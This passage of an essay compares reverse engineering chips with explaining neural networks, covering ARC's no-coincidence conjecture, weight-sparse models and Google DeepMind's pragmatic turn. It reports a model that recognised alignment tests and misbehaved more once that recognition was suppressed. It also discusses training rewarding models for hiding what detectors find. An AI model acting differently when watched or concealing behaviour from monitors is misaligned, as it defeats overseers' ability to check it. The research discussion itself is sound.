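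Descriptions of a chip aren't unique either, as the example of adding 1 or subtracting 15 showed. But any two descriptions that pass an equivalence check predict the same outputs for every input, so an analyst can usually choose the more convenient one. Two explanations of a network, however, may fit every tested input and still disagree about others. They may also assign different roles to the same neuron, which matters to anyone who plans to monitor or change it.

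The lack of an exact check is the most serious problem for the hopeful argument's last step. Agents recovered RTL code cheaply because a checker caught their mistakes. An agent explaining a network would have only a partial measure to work towards, and might find explanations that score well but are wrong. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger raises a similar doubt (Krueger, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, 2022). Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, which might favour reverse engineering, but only if people can reliably recognise a good explanation of a network. Krueger thinks this assumption may be impossible to verify.

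### What counts as correct

LOCA doesn't need a specification, because the recovered code can be checked against the netlist. Researchers can likewise check an explanation of a neural network against the network's behaviour. The lack of a specification matters more when someone asks whether that behaviour is acceptable.

A chip's designers usually wrote down what it should do, although the document may be incomplete and an analyst may not have it. A neural network's training data shows which outputs are desirable for particular examples, but not how the network should compute them or what it should do with an input nobody anticipated. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's plans, includes a mathematical function for scoring a model's outputs among the ingredients needed to align a powerful AI. The researcher calls this function the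 most neglected part of the agenda, and doubts that any concise set of rules captures morality well.

Azriel and colleagues note that the reverse engineering problem has no formal definition, even for chips, and that defining "full understanding" is "not exactly an engineering question". Much of the disagreement about whether people can fully explain a chip or a network is about what counts as an explanation.

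### Access to the system

Neural networks are clearly easier to access than chips. Imaging a chip is slow and destroys it, whereas a developer can read every weight and activation of a network without error, copy the network, run the same input any number of times and change any value partway through a run. Outside researchers can do the same if the weights are public.

However, an analyst who has an error-free netlist can simulate it and gain nearly the same access. Most of the problems in the earlier sections arise after the analyst has that netlist. In Jonas and Kording's study of the 6502, for example, complete data made experiments easier but did not show which ones to do.

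Neural network developers have two advantages over chip analysts. They can save copies of a network throughout training and see when a behaviour first appears. They can also train a new network to be easier to read, as Gao and colleagues did, whereas someone studying a competitor's chip can't ask for a more readable one.

The doubtful conclusion therefore doesn't follow from its premises alone. Being designed, exact and built from known parts makes chips easier to explain, but neural networks have the advantages of gradients, perfect access and the freedom to retrain. The conclusion also requires that the chips' advantages outweigh those of the networks.

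### Must a surprising property have an explanation?

Both arguments assume that a trained network has a complete explanation, whether or not people can find it. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* questions this assumption, because a model may take up a terabyte and there may be no explanation of it short enough for a person to grasp.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states part of this question mathematically. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, there should be some explanation, even if nobody could prove the pattern.

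ARC's version is about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

Take n = 10. Of the possible 30-bit inputs, 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so, and the chance that none does is roughly one in 10<sup>445</sup>. In general it is about

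e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup>

A circuit with this property almost certainly has it for a reason. For example, a circuit that inverts every bit has it because an input ending in ten zeros gives an output ending in ten ones.

The conjecture is that some fast program V can check such reasons. V receives a circuit and a hint, and must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, there is a hint that makes V accept, and the length of the hint is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size.
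- For 99% of random circuits, no hint makes V accept.

ARC first tried a simpler coincidence, in which an ordinary circuit outputs 1 for every input. This version failed partly because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without using any explanation. Many kinds of random circuit also give the same output for nearly every input, so the property wasn't surprising.

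The 99% figure matters because deciding whether a circuit has property P is at least as hard as proving that a Boolean formula has no solution. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. It would mean that every unsolvable formula has a reasonably short proof that it is unsolvable. By allowing V some mistakes, ARC asks for good evidence instead of a proof. The weaker version may still be a strong claim, since *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, it implies much stronger versions of itself.

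No one seems to have published a proof or a refutation. Even if the conjecture is true, it promises less than a readable explanation of a network:

- The hint can be longer than the circuit. ARC suspects that a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size would do, but for a large language model that could still mean hundreds of billions of symbols.
- People need not be able to understand it. ARC wants explanations that a program can use, for example to estimate how often a model will fail badly.
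- An accepted hint doesn't prove that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. It then has about a 37% chance of having property P, so V has to accept some circuits of this kind that lack it.
- The hint may exist without anyone being able to find it.

The last problem resembles the obfuscated circuits in the previous section. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that if an adversary obfuscated a network's weights thoroughly enough, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC hopes to avoid this by watching the training process and recording structure as it forms. A chip company that keeps its RTL code has a similar record of where the netlist came from.

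For simple layered networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output from the weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that such an estimate would miss. According to the same account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding and using this structure, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

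### Complete explanation, partial tools or a different design

Researchers who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to work on. Olah thinks large networks are worth trying to reverse engineer because people have often managed to understand very large programs, such as operating systems. Gao wants to understand networks fully, and compares working without that understanding to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, while a proper debugger can reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects a method to fail less unpredictably on future models if people know why it works.

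As evidence of progress, Gao cites a 2022 study whose explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads. Researchers can now explain similar behaviours in weight-sparse models with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head in the earlier study had 64 channels). The comparison overstates the progress, as Gao partly concedes, because the researchers trained the newer models to be interpretable. Gao next aims for a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, but accepts that full understanding might be impossible.

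A commenter on Gao's essay objects that no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind. Answering a single question with certainty would be no easier, because one would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Certifying that a netlist contains no Trojan presents the same difficulty. The commenter adds that some networks compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes even approximate explanations unreliable. The commenter sees little reason to call an explanation complete if the goal is only to make it more robust than others.

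Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had largely given up on complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed with the field's progress, including its own, and found that most techniques struggled with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. It now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

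One of the team's examples is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the company's alignment tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They did not need to explain the rest of the network to do this. HAWKEYE can similarly find a cipher without explaining the rest of the chip.

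Another commenter on Gao's essay argues that training a model against a partial tool's warnings rewards the model for hiding what the tool detects. This would introduce an adversary that ordinary training lacks. Detectors of known Trojans show how narrow such a tool's protection can be.

Krueger would put more effort into building systems that people understand from the start. Deep learning produces capable systems that nobody understands well, and better reverse engineering would make them clearer. More principled designs are easier to understand but less capable, and better engineering would improve them. Competition favours reverse engineering and safety favours engineering, but Krueger regards them as two routes to the same goal and doesn't think researchers have to choose only one.

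Chip designers can sometimes make a design easier to check with almost no overhead, for example by leaving out cells that look alike under a microscope. Weight-sparse networks, by contrast, are very inefficient. Krueger's proposal therefore depends on finding a much cheaper way to build understandable AI systems.

A commenter replied to Krueger that a large, well-organised program can still contain interactions its engineers never intended, so they would have to study the finished system anyway. Krueger agreed that any system needs testing before people use it, but thought the main obstacle on both routes was that someone has to understand the explanation. Krueger saw no reason why reverse engineering would make that easier.
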